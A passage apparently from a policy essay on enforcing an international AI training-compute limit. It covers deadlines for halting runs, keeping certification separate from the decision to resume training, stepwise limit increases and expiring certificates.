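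However, a fixed number of hours would soon be out of date. The parties could agree on a formula, such as requiring officials to stop a run within half the time it would take at the largest site. For the 29-day run, officials would have about two weeks. If computing needs fell to a third in a year, the limit would drop to less than 5 days without new negotiations. Someone would still have to estimate how large a dangerous run is, and the technical panel should publish a range for that estimate.

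The certifier should not also decide whether to resume training. Under the Pressler Amendment, the person who judged the evidence also wanted the aid to continue. If the roles were separate, the panel would declare whether the coalition met the binding requirements. Leaders could resume only after a pass, and could still choose not to. Panel members who disagreed with the verdict would publish their reasons, and so would those who accepted it on different grounds, as METR did. If two of seven members thought the coalition had passed only because the mock violator was clumsy, leaders and the public should know.

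Raising the limit in stages would reduce the damage from a mistaken pass, and Finke also envisages gradual increases. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes two tenfold steps or about seven doublings, and doublings give the certifier more chances to halt the increases. But even with doublings, training runs would become more powerful faster than the limit rose, because methods would also improve. If the limit doubled every six months, it would rise 128-fold in three and a half years, while better methods made each operation about 47 times as productive. Together, these changes would make a run at the final limit equivalent to about 6,000 runs at the original limit with the original methods.

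Each certificate should expire after perhaps six months, or earlier if a larger site opens or a government suspends one of the powers the coalition relied on. If the coalition had not passed a new test by then, the limit would automatically return to its previous level. That would stop further runs above the old limit but would not remove the models developers had already trained, so the coalition should retest at least a month before the certificate expires.
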